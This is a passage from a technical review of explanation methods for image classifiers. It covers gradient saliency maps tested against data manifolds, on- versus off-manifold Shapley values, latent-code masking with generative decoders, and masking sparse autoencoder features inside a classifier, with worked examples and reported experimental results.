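projects any list of pixel values onto it.

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, used this projection to test saliency maps computed from a classifier's gradient. A map $a$ gives one number to each of the $d$ pixels, so it is also a direction in which the image could change. The projection splits it into a part $Pa$ along the manifold and a part $a - Pa$ at right angles to it. The fraction in tangent space is

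$$\frac{\lVert Pa \rVert}{\lVert a \rVert},$$

and the hypothesis is that maps with a higher fraction are more "structured and explanatory". A random map spreads its squared length evenly over $d$ directions, of which $k$ lie in the tangent space, so its fraction is about $\sqrt{k/d}$ rather than zero.

In the four-pixel example, the decoder that copies pair means has a Jacobian with columns $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. The gradient of $x_1 + x_2$ lies entirely in the tangent space, so its fraction is 1. The gradient of $10(x_4 - x_3)$ is $(0,0,-10,10)$, which has a fraction of 0 even though it shows exactly what that classifier uses. For the classifier that adds the two scores, the fraction is 0.10, compared with about 0.7 for a random map. This low fraction indicates something odd about the classifier if natural images really do have equal third and fourth pixels, and a flaw in the autoencoder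 if they don't.

### Saliency maps on images with a known manifold

Nobody knows the tangent space of a real photograph, so Bordt and colleagues generated images for which they could calculate it. They trained a VAE on handwritten digits, and an auxiliary classifier to predict the original labels from the codes and reconstructions. Then they sampled codes from the prior, decoded them and labelled the resulting images with the auxiliary classifier. Holes in the latent space don't matter here, because every image the decoder produces counts as data. They trained a new classifier on the generated images, which classified more than 99 percent of test images correctly, and explained its predictions.

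These digits have 32×32 pixels and a code of ten entries, so they lie on a ten-dimensional manifold in a 1,024-dimensional space. Realistic samples of CIFAR-10 photographs would have required a very long code, so Bordt and colleagues passed the real photographs through an autoencoder with a 144-entry code and used the reconstructions with their original labels. They also tested enlarged digits, handwritten letters, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina.

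They compared the plain gradient with Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Input × Gradient, which are all derived from it. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and Input × Gradient multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. The table gives the mean fractions they report for the small digits. The last column gives the squares of these means, which are roughly the share of each map's squared length that lies in the tangent space.

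| Map | Mean fraction in tangent space | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.10 | 1% |
| Plain gradient | 0.31 | 10% |
| Input × Gradient | 0.40 | 16% |
| Plain gradient, adversarially trained classifier | 0.68 | 46% |

The plain gradient did better than chance on all six datasets. Bordt and colleagues report that the three derived methods improved on it on every dataset, although elsewhere in the paper they make an exception for SmoothGrad on the small digits. Input × Gradient had the highest fraction on small digits and CIFAR-10, and SmoothGrad on letters, X-rays and retinas.

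A map can have a higher fraction without capturing more about the classifier. The decoder hardly changes the black background of digit images, and Input × Gradient sets the map to zero wherever the image is black. Setting random noise to zero in the same places would probably raise its fraction too.

A user study asked people to compare pictures without telling them about explanations or manifolds. In 300 comparisons on CIFAR-10, they judged that Input × Gradient (mean fraction 0.43) highlighted the object better 217 times and that the plain gradient (0.27) did so 36 times. In 600 comparisons of two maps for the same digit, they found the map with the higher fraction more structured 315 times and the other one 143 times. When they compared the tangent part of a map with the perpendicular part, they chose the tangent part 580 times and the perpendicular part 0 times.

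This is strong evidence that people prefer maps that follow the manifold. But the participants did not know what the classifier used, so their answers measure plausibility, not faithfulness. In a shorter version published in 2023, Bordt and colleagues accordingly make the narrower claim that such maps are "perceptually-aligned".

A further experiment removed the pixels that each method ranked highest, retrained the classifier and measured how much accuracy fell. Retraining prevents the classifier from failing merely because the altered images are unfamiliar. Input × Gradient did best among the four methods on the small digits. Ranking pixels by how far each one lies in the tangent space did even better, although this ranking does not use the classifier. On these digits, a method can therefore score well by using only knowledge of the data. Bordt and colleagues note that the ranking would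 fail on images that also contain objects unrelated to the label.

### Accuracy does not align the gradient

Before training, the classifier's gradient is no closer to the tangent space than a random map. It moves towards the tangent space quickly in the early steps, then drifts away as the classifier fits the labels more closely. Adversarial training, which exposes the classifier to deliberately altered images, avoids this drift. It raised the fraction of the gradient lying in the tangent space on all four datasets for which Bordt and colleagues report it. They recommend adversarial training, but it produces a different classifier, so a clear map of that classifier does not explain the ordinary one.

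High accuracy does not ensure that a classifier's gradient lies in the tangent space of the data manifold. Suppose the third and fourth pixels are equal in every image. The classifiers $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 + 10(x_4 - x_3)$ then give the same score to every image, so no test on such images can distinguish them. Yet the fraction of the gradient's length that lies in the tangent space is 1 for the first and 0.10 for the second. Bordt and colleagues prove a stronger result, that ordinary training can lead to such gradients. They construct a classification problem in which an idealised, very wide network makes no errors, but its gradient lies in the tangent space for nearly half of the data and at right angles to it for nearly half.

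They also conclude that following the manifold is necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient. A direction drawn at random from the tangent space looks structured and has a fraction of 1 but is unrelated to the classifier. An explanation must therefore also pass tests of whether it depends on the classifier, such as the weight randomisation that Cohen and colleagues applied to Latent Shift.

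This limits what the fraction can show about latent explanations. For small shifts, the change that Latent Shift draws is a combination of the columns of $J$, so its fraction is 1 for any classifier. Computing the tangent space from a second, independently trained autoencoder would be a better check of whether a small latent edit follows the manifold. Even with this check, the experiments by Bordt and colleagues would not test the failure that matters most for latent masking, which is a classifier relying on details that the decoder leaves out. Their classifiers were trained on decoded images and could not learn from those details, but a classifier trained on real photographs can.

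Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, show what a low fraction means for the classifier's behaviour. If $g$ is the gradient and $u$ is faint random noise, the score changes by about $g \cdot u$. The share of the mean squared change that comes from the off-manifold part of the noise is then

$$\frac{\lVert g - Pg \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2},$$

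which equals 1 minus the square of the fraction. For the ordinary digit classifier, with a mean fraction of 0.31, this is about 90 percent. However, 1,014 of the 1,024 directions in the noise are off the manifold. Per direction, the classifier responds about eleven times as strongly along the manifold, in squared terms. The off-manifold response is still a fact about the classifier, and projecting it away makes the map clearer by leaving it out.

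Srinivas and colleagues also argue that staying on the data manifold is too loose a requirement. In photographs of cats and dogs with unrelated backgrounds, changing the background keeps the image natural but should not affect the label. They prove that an ideal classifier's gradient lies in a smaller set of directions, those that change the evidence for the class. A map may therefore follow the data manifold perfectly and still highlight the background.

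### Credit for a feature the classifier never reads

A different objection concerns Shapley values, which de Mijolla and colleagues applied to latent codes. With two features $A$ and $B$, there are only two orders to average over: $A$ becomes known either first or after $B$. Let $v(S)$ be the expected score when only the features in $S$ are known. It has two common definitions:

$$v_{\text{off}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[\Phi(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{on}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Phi(x') \mid x'_S = x_S\bigr].$$

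Here $\bar S$ contains the unknown features. The off-manifold definition takes them from another input chosen at random, which can create combinations of features that never occur. The on-manifold, or conditional, definition takes them only from inputs that agree with $x$ on the known features.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a simple case in which the definitions disagree. $A$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, $B$ always equals $A$, and the classifier reads only $A$, so $\Phi = A$. For the input $(1,1)$ the score is 1 and the average is ½, which leaves ½ to divide. Under the on-manifold definition, knowing that $B = 1$ reveals that $A = 1$. Therefore $v(\emptyset) = ½$, while $v(\{A\})$, $v(\{B\})$ and $v(\{A,B\})$ are all 1. Each feature adds ½ if it comes first and nothing if it comes second:

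$$\phi_A = \phi_B = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 + 0\right) = \tfrac14 .$$

$B$ receives half of the credit although the classifier does not use it. Under the off-manifold definition, the value of $A$ is spliced in from another input and does not depend on $B$, so $v(\{B\})$ stays at ½, which gives $\phi_A = ½$ and $\phi_B = 0$.

The correlation does not have to be perfect. If $B$ equals $A$ with probability $r$, then $\phi_B = (r - ½)/2$ on the manifold, which is still 0.225 when $r$ is 0.95. $\phi_B$ is zero only when the features are independent.

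The same calculation for other classifiers shows a drawback of the on-manifold definition. All four classifiers in the table produce the same score for every input that can occur.

| Classifier | Off-manifold credit for $A$ and $B$ | On-manifold credit for $A$ and $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | ½ and 0 | ¼ and ¼ |
| $B$ | 0 and ½ | ¼ and ¼ |
| $(A+B)/2$ | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ |
| $A \times B$ | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ |

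On-manifold values cannot distinguish a classifier that reads only $A$ from one that reads only $B$. Off-manifold values distinguish them by running the classifier on $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which never occur. Janzing and colleagues accept the use of such inputs because they regard the classifier as a device whose inputs cause its output, and setting one input by hand does not change the others, however the features are related in the world. On this view, averaging without conditioning is the correct way to drop a feature.

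### True to the model or true to the data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend the on-manifold definition in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The output of a formula such as $\Phi = A$ is obvious at $(0,1)$, but a trained network may output anything there, so an off-manifold Shapley value can depend heavily on outputs that training did not control.

Frye and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with a known answer. Each of 10,000 data points had 20 features. In 99 percent of the points, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1 percent, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A detector identified the outliers without error, and they counted an explanation as correct if those five features received the five largest Shapley values. Off-manifold explanations were wrong in a quarter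 of cases at the lowest noise level and in two thirds at the highest. On-manifold explanations were wrong far less often.

Splicing causes the errors. Replacing some features of a normal point near 0 with those of a normal point near 1 creates an outlier. The example is convincing, but it suits the on-manifold method because the detector's only task is to flag unusual combinations of features. Frye and colleagues also knew the exact distribution of the data, so errors from a generative model could not affect the result.

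Another of their experiments compared two income classifiers that agree on 98.5 percent of people in a census. The off-manifold value for sex was zero for one classifier but not for the other, while the on-manifold explanations were similar for both. The on-manifold result is more useful to an auditor who wants to know whether decisions vary with sex.

But Frye and colleagues also prove something that weakens the case for using on-manifold values to explain a particular classifier. If the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, then

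$$v_{\text{on}}(S) = p(y \mid x_S),$$

the true probability of class $y$ given the known features. The classifier has disappeared from the formula, so every perfect classifier receives the same explanation, whichever of several redundant features it reads. They confirmed the connection using survey data on drug use. On-manifold values for a single random forest closely matched the average gain in accuracy from each feature across 1,024 separately trained forests, one for every subset of ten features.

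In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right definition depends on the question. They trained a linear model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but on-manifold values still gave it importance because it correlates with features the model uses. This could help reveal a proxy for a sensitive attribute, but it would mislead someone who wants to change the prediction.

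For a model of loan defaults, Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features and set the highest-ranked ones to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they used off-manifold rankings. This is almost guaranteed for a linear model with weights $\beta_i$ and feature means $\mu_i$, because the off-manifold value $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ is exactly how much the model's output falls when feature $i$ is set to its mean.

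The goal of a second test was to learn about biology rather than about a model. It used real measurements of 1,000 genes and an outcome constructed to depend on 40 of them. On-manifold values recovered more of these 40 genes than off-manifold values did when the model relied on few features. Off-manifold values did about as well when the model spread its weight across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the on-manifold calculation took six hours.

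Chen and colleagues conclude that most users of explanations want to understand the model and should therefore use the off-manifold definition. That seems right for finding out what an image classifier uses, but only if the classifier's outputs on spliced inputs are not artefacts, and for images they often are. Neither definition avoids this problem. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also notes that exact on-manifold values for $d$ features require $2^d$ different distributions, about a million for 20 features.

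*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a compromise that depends on the causal relations between features. It gives the off-manifold values when two features share a common cause and the on-manifold values when they influence each other. Applying it to photographs would require knowing these relations first. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between on-manifold and off-manifold values controversial.

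### One latent value for two features

Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting the classifier's input in terms of independent underlying factors, because both definitions give the same values when the features are independent. Latent masking attempts something similar. For example, *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) replaces the pixels of radar images with the latent codes of an image generator because pixels are not independent. The entries of a latent code are not automatically independent either, as the codes on a circle showed, but suppose that training has made them so.

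In the photographs discussed earlier, chocolate sauce always comes with a spoon. A short code does not need to store the two separately, so one entry $z_1$ may determine whether both objects appear or neither does. Masking $z_1$ then removes both, which lowers the score of a classifier that responds only to spoons. With equal probabilities as before, $z_1$ receives the whole ½ under either definition of the Shapley value. This is correct, since the classifier does depend on $z_1$.

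A user who sees the sauce disappear and names the entry "sauce" makes a mistake, because the entry represents both the sauce and the spoon. On-manifold Shapley values would at least have given the spoon half of the credit. The latent explanation gives all of the credit to the pair, and neither more samples nor a better mask could divide that credit between them.

Separating the effects of the spoon and the sauce requires an image of a spoon without sauce. If the training photographs contain no such image, it lies off their manifold, and a decoder that stays on the manifold will never generate it. Yet the image is realistic, unlike a grey patch. Anyone can photograph a clean spoon, and the classifier's output for that photograph would show which object matters. Such realistic but missing combinations are the most informative inputs for testing which of two correlated features matters, and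 a strict rule to stay on the training manifold excludes them.

If the combination is rare in the training photographs rather than absent, a longer code may store the spoon and the sauce in separate entries. Masking the spoon's entry then tests the right feature only if the decoder removes the spoon and leaves the sauce. This needs checking, because the decoder was trained on few such photographs.

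### Validating the generative model

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, classify explanation methods by five choices that users rarely see: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference the method compares the input with, which path it follows between the two, which altered inputs it samples, and what quantity it passes back through the network. In their example, the score is $x_1 x_2$ and the input is $(1,1)$. Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½ when the reference is $(0,0)$, but gives $x_1$ 0 and $x_2$ 1 when the reference is $(1,0)$. Neither result is wrong, because each explains a comparison with a different reference.

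They recommend keeping altered inputs on the data manifold, for instance with a generative model, but point out that this adds a model "whose own validity must be verified". In latent masking, the decoder determines how the image looks when a feature is masked, so an error in the decoder changes the explanation even if the classifier stays the same.

Frye and colleagues provide one concrete measure of validity. Their VAE has an extra encoder that maps the known features of an input to a distribution over codes, from which the decoder fills in the unknown features. To test it, they hide features of real data, let the model complete them, and compare the average score $\hat v(S)$ of the completions with the classifier's score on the real input:

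$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\Phi(x) - \hat v(S))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\Phi(x) - v_{\text{on}}(S))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(v_{\text{on}}(S) - \hat v(S))^2\bigr].$$

The first term on the right remains even with perfect completions, because the hidden features could have had several values. The second is the generative model's error. The table compares the total for random splicing, for the VAE, and for a network trained to predict $v_{\text{on}}(S)$ without generating completions.

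| Data | Splicing | VAE | Direct prediction | Perfect completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Shellfish measurements | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

The VAE beats splicing on all four datasets, but its error is still sizeable. On the drug survey, the second term is 0.0536 − 0.0436 = 0.0100, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.10 in a probability. On the digits, perfect completions would do at least about as well as direct prediction, so the VAE's typical error is about 0.12 or more. This is large for an average over ten classes, because most classes have probabilities near zero for any given digit. Shapley values are calculated from differences between such estimates, and many of those differences are smaller than the typical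 error.

Direct prediction is more accurate, but it produces no images for a user to inspect and must be retrained for every classifier. A VAE can serve several classifiers, though its error still has to be measured for each.

This measure has two limitations for latent masking. It tests completions of partly hidden inputs, so one still has to compare the classifier's scores before and after reconstruction. It also averages over the data, so it penalizes a model that never generates a spoon without sauce very little if photographs of spoons without sauce are rare. To check for this failure, one can count how often the spoon appears without sauce in generated images and in held-out photographs. The two rates should agree, and the classifier should respond to the generated examples as it does to the real ones.

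In the example of Janzing and colleagues, $B$ would still get half of the credit even with perfect agreement with the data. Testing whether an explanation is true to the classifier requires classifiers whose reliance on a feature has been measured independently. Lei You, in *DECAF* (2026), obtained such measurements with rendered scenes in which each factor, such as wall colour, can change on its own. The classifiers had to recognise an object's shape, but wall colour was correlated with the label in training. Reversing this correlation at test time lowered the accuracy of classifiers that relied on the wall, so the loss of accuracy showed how much each one relied on it. Across 52 training checkpoints, the difference between DECAF's scores for wall and shape correlated with this loss at 0.936.

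The same scenes could validate a decoder. For each classifier, one would change the wall colour through the latent code and compare the change in the score with the change when the renderer makes the same edit. If the two agree, both for classifiers that rely on the wall and for those that ignore it, the decoder is changing the wall colour as intended. If the decoder also alters the object, the scores of classifiers that rely on shape will change when they should not.

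## Masking sparse autoencoder features inside the classifier

The decoders discussed so far produce images, so the explanation depends on the quality of those images. Another approach leaves the image unchanged and edits the classifier's activations, the numbers that one of its layers passes to the next. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct these activations, and masking an entry of its code removes something from the classifier's own representation. This approach doesn't need to generate realistic images, but the masked activations should still resemble those the later layers normally receive, and people can't check this by eye.

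### A longer code with few active values

Let $a$ be the list of activations at one position in the image, and let $g$ be the layers that follow. A sparse autoencoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W(a-b) + c\bigr), \qquad \hat a = b + \sum_k z_k d_k .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $W$, $b$ and $c$ are learned, and each $d_k$ is a learned direction, usually of length 1. A direction and its value $z_k$ together make up a feature. Training minimises

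$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k .$$

The sparse autoencoder's code is much longer than its input. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) used 24,576 features for 768 activations in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. The usual reason, set out by Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, is that a single unit of a network often responds to several unrelated things. The network may represent more features than it has units by using overlapping directions, and a longer code has room to give each feature its own entry.

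A code this long could copy its input, but the penalty discourages copying. Suppose $a = (3, 4)$ and $b = 0$. Copying needs two entries, 3 and 4, and incurs a penalty of $7\lambda$. A single feature with the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ needs one entry of 5 and incurs a penalty of $5\lambda$. Training therefore favours directions that recur in the activations, and most entries are zero at any one position. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, found that an average of 76 of 3,072 features were active in one setting and 552 of 6,144 in another.

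Sparsity reduces the number of features a user has to test and interpret, much as a short code does for images. Zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing, so a user testing features one at a time only has to try the active ones. Users usually interpret each one by looking at the image patches that activate it most strongly.

Sparsity does not make the features meaningful, however. Chiaburu and colleagues had a language model guess from captions what a feature responds to, then predict its activation on other patches. They scored features as more interpretable when these predictions were more accurate, and a user study supported the score. Standard measures, including reconstruction quality and sparsity, did not correlate with the score or with one another, so good values on them are not evidence that a person can interpret the code.

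### Removing a feature and keeping the error

Masking feature $k$ means encoding the activations $a$, setting $z_k$ to zero, decoding the result and running the later layers on it instead of on $a$. The change in the score measures the feature's contribution. As with images, reconstruction error can distort this measurement, because $g(\hat a)$ may differ from $g(a)$ even before any feature is masked.

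Stevens and colleagues therefore add the error $a - \hat a$ back after decoding. Since the decoder is linear, everything except the masked feature cancels:

$$a' = \hat a - z_k d_k + (a - \hat a) = a - z_k d_k .$$

If no feature is masked, the network receives exactly its original activations. The same simple subtraction isn't possible with an image decoder, because the decoder is not linear.

Adding the error $a - \hat a$ back to the reconstruction restores the score but does not explain it, as with the residual of an image autoencoder. Suppose $a = (3, 4, 0.2)$, $b = 0$, and the only active feature has the direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the value 5, so $\hat a = (3, 4, 0)$. This reconstruction keeps 99.8 percent of the squared length of $a$, but if the later layers compute the score as $a_1 + 20a_3$, replacing $a$ with $\hat a$ lowers it from 7 to 3. Zeroing the feature lowers the score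 from 3 to 0 without the error and from 7 to 4 with it. In both cases, 3 of the original 7 is attributed to the feature and the other 4 is not attributed to any feature.

The two versions give the same result here because the score is linear. They can differ when the later layers are nonlinear, and adding the reconstruction error back is better in that case because the edit starts from activations that a real image produced. One should still report the difference between $g(a)$ and $g(\hat a)$, which shows how much of the score the code does not capture.

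### Eight aircraft features

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) compared masking features with blurring the image. The classifier, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny, sorted photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2 percent accuracy. Just before its final averaging step, it represented each photograph as a 7×7 grid with 768 activations per cell. A sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features explained 99.78 percent of the variance in these activations.

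Sharma hand-picked eight features whose strongest patches showed recognisable things, such as landing gear, cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings. Each feature was tested on the 50 test patches that activated it most. One test blurred the patch, or the 3×3 block of patches around it, and compared the effect with blurring a random patch or block in the same photograph. The other test zeroed the feature in one cell or in all 49 cells, and compared the effect with zeroing a random feature. This second test measured the drop from the score of the unmasked reconstruction, without adding the reconstruction error back.

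The table gives the average fall in the raw score of the correct class and how often the predicted class changed.

| Change | Fall in score | Fall, random control | Class changed | Class changed, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Blur a 3×3 block | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% | 4.5% |
| Zero the feature in one cell | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Zero the feature in all cells | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |

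For all eight features, blurring the selected patch lowered the raw score more than blurring a random patch did, although for two of them it lowered the probability of the correct class slightly less. Zeroing a feature everywhere had about 1/46 of the effect of blurring the selected patch. Sharma suggests that the evidence for an aircraft type is spread over many features and places, so removing one feature leaves most of it intact.

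That is plausible, but the comparison is uneven. Blurring a block removes everything visible there, including what other features respond to, while zeroing a feature removes only a single direction. The controls are also weak, because a random patch may show mostly sky, and a random feature in a sparse code is usually inactive, so zeroing it does nothing.

The code may also have been weakly sparse. Sharma does not report how many features were active at once, and the sparsity penalty was about 800 times weaker per unit of activation than Li's, though the activations were on different scales. If hundreds of features contribute to a classification, each one will look unimportant when masked alone. Zeroing all the active features in the block together would be a fairer comparison with the blur. Sharma proposes testing groups of related features.

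### Where a feature is active and what activates it

Blurring the selected patch lowered the feature's activation there by 0.310 on average, while blurring the whole block lowered it by 1.578. Much of what activates these features therefore seems to lie outside the patch where they are most active.

Attention in a transformer mixes information from the whole image, so a sparse autoencoder feature can be active far from its cause. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) studies this problem in the vision transformer CLIP. Its method, CaFE, traces a feature's activation back through the sparse autoencoder and the transformer to the image patches responsible for it. In one picture, a feature labelled "Despair" was most active on a patch of floor in the background, but CaFE traced it to spilled pills. According to Han and colleagues, the feature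 responds only when the pills appear together with a frowning face.

The test of CaFE started from a blank image and added patches in order of importance. The feature's activation recovered faster with CaFE's ordering than when the most active patches were added first. A mostly blank image is off-manifold, so the test shares a weakness with grey patches, but both rankings were tested on the same blank background.

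They also checked the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Features active away from their cause were rare in the early layers but reached about 14 percent in layer 22, where many stood for abstract ideas such as "three". Most features are therefore active roughly where their cause is. But a user who names a feature after its brightest patch will sometimes name the wrong thing, and zeroing the feature cannot correct the mistake, because the score would fall by the same amount whether the user called it "floor" or "pills".

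### Single features that change the prediction

In other networks, editing one feature has changed the predicted class. Stevens and colleagues selected the wing of a blue jay in a photograph and found a feature that responded to blue feathers in other pictures. Suppressing it changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. When they removed a "sand" feature from every patch of a beach scene, the network relabelled the sand as earth or water and left the other regions almost unchanged.

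These edits are good tests of what a feature means because one can predict the result. If a feature stands for blue feathers, masking it should change the prediction from blue jay to a bird of similar shape but another colour. However, these are selected examples without success rates, so they show that one feature can decide a class, but not how often this happens.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, measured accuracy over a whole test set and made the edits permanent by changing the classifier's last layer. The autoencoder is simpler than the one above, with a short code whose entries can be negative. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight of activation $j$ in the score of class $i$, and $c_j$ is the $j$-th number in the direction of the chosen feature, the edited weight is

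$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\ 1 - \alpha |c_j|),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. On a set of ten easily distinguished classes, suppressing the strongest feature for "church" reduced the accuracy on churches to nearly zero and hardly affected the other classes.

However, this edit also weakens any other feature that uses the same activations. It shrinks the weights on activation $j$ by the same factor for every class, which has the same effect as shrinking the activation itself in every image, whether or not the feature is active there. With 100 classes instead of ten, features overlapped more (one responded to babies, boys and girls), and strong edits had more side effects.

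The strongest feature for "church" is also nearly equivalent to the class itself, so suppressing it reveals little about which parts of a church the classifier uses. Suppressing a feature for tower-like shapes was more informative. It lowered the accuracy on petrol pumps but not on churches, and Flovik suggests that the classifier can recognize churches from other evidence, such as stained glass. This agrees with Sharma's explanation of the small effects in the aircraft study. If several features are each enough for the decision, removing one at a time makes all of them look unimportant.

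To measure how much a class relies on a feature, Flovik computes the smallest $\alpha$ that brings the class score, without its constant term, down to zero. For weak edits this is approximately

$$\alpha_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}a_j}{\sum_j |c_j|\,w_{ij}a_j}.$$

A low value means the score depends mostly on activations the feature uses heavily. The approximation worked reasonably well for a convolutional network but poorly for a transformer, which requires a numerical search for the threshold.

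### Features that depend on the training run

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn different features, which casts doubt on explanations that assume the features belong to the classifier. Li tested whether this matters for masking, using two general image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li paired each feature with the one in a second autoencoder whose direction was most similar overall, removed each feature separately, and compared the changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

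The share of pairs that passed was 12 percent in a middle layer of DINOv2, 41 percent in a late layer of SigLIP and 70 percent in a late layer of DINOv2 with a shorter code. No pair passed when the partners were shuffled, so chance does not explain the matches. Yet in the middle layer, a user who retrained the autoencoder would usually find that removing "the same" feature had a different effect. Feature splitting does not seem to be the main cause, because replacing the partner with a combination of up to eight features hardly raised the number of passes. The middle layer also had the least sparse code, but the settings differed in layer, encoder or code length too, so the experiment cannot show whether sparsity was responsible.

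Flovik obtained more stable results with ten autoencoders. The autoencoders learned different codes, but suppressing the strongest feature for a class lowered accuracy on that class in nearly the same way with each one. Conclusions about a whole class may therefore be more stable under retraining than conclusions about individual features. To check a particular feature, a user can train a second autoencoder and compare what the two matching features add to the activations. This comparison doesn't require running the later layers, and in Li's experiments it predicted the outcome correctly for about 99 percent of pairs.

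### Activations the later layers have never received

Zero was a poor replacement value for image codes because it could move a code into a hole in the latent space. It is a more natural choice for a sparse feature, which is already inactive at most positions. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared zeroing a feature with replacing it by its mean in language models, in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Replacing a feature by its mean also changes positions where the feature was inactive.

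Even when each value is ordinary, the combination can be unusual. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Both $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside. They also found that a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions differ measurably from natural activations even without masking. Adding the reconstruction error back removes that difference, but not the one that masking causes. It may also introduce a conflict, because the error comes from the original image and may contain traces of the masked feature.

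Grant and colleagues consider such a shift harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, but harmful if it activates parts of the network that natural inputs leave unused, because the output may then seem to confirm a hypothesis for the wrong reason. The risk is probably greater when more of the network follows the edit. An edit in an early layer passes through many nonlinear steps. In the aircraft study, little more than averaging and a linear layer followed the edit, so unusual activations had few ways to trigger unexpected behaviour.

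Users sometimes need to test unusual combinations of features. If a classifier has separate features for spoons and chocolate sauce, zeroing the sauce feature tests the effect of a spoon without sauce, a combination that an image decoder may be unable to draw. However, when the two objects always appear together, the sparsity penalty favors a single combined feature. Two features at right angles, each with the value 1, have a penalty of $2\lambda$, while one feature that combines them has a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. The autoencoder would then learn one feature for both objects, and masking could not separate them.
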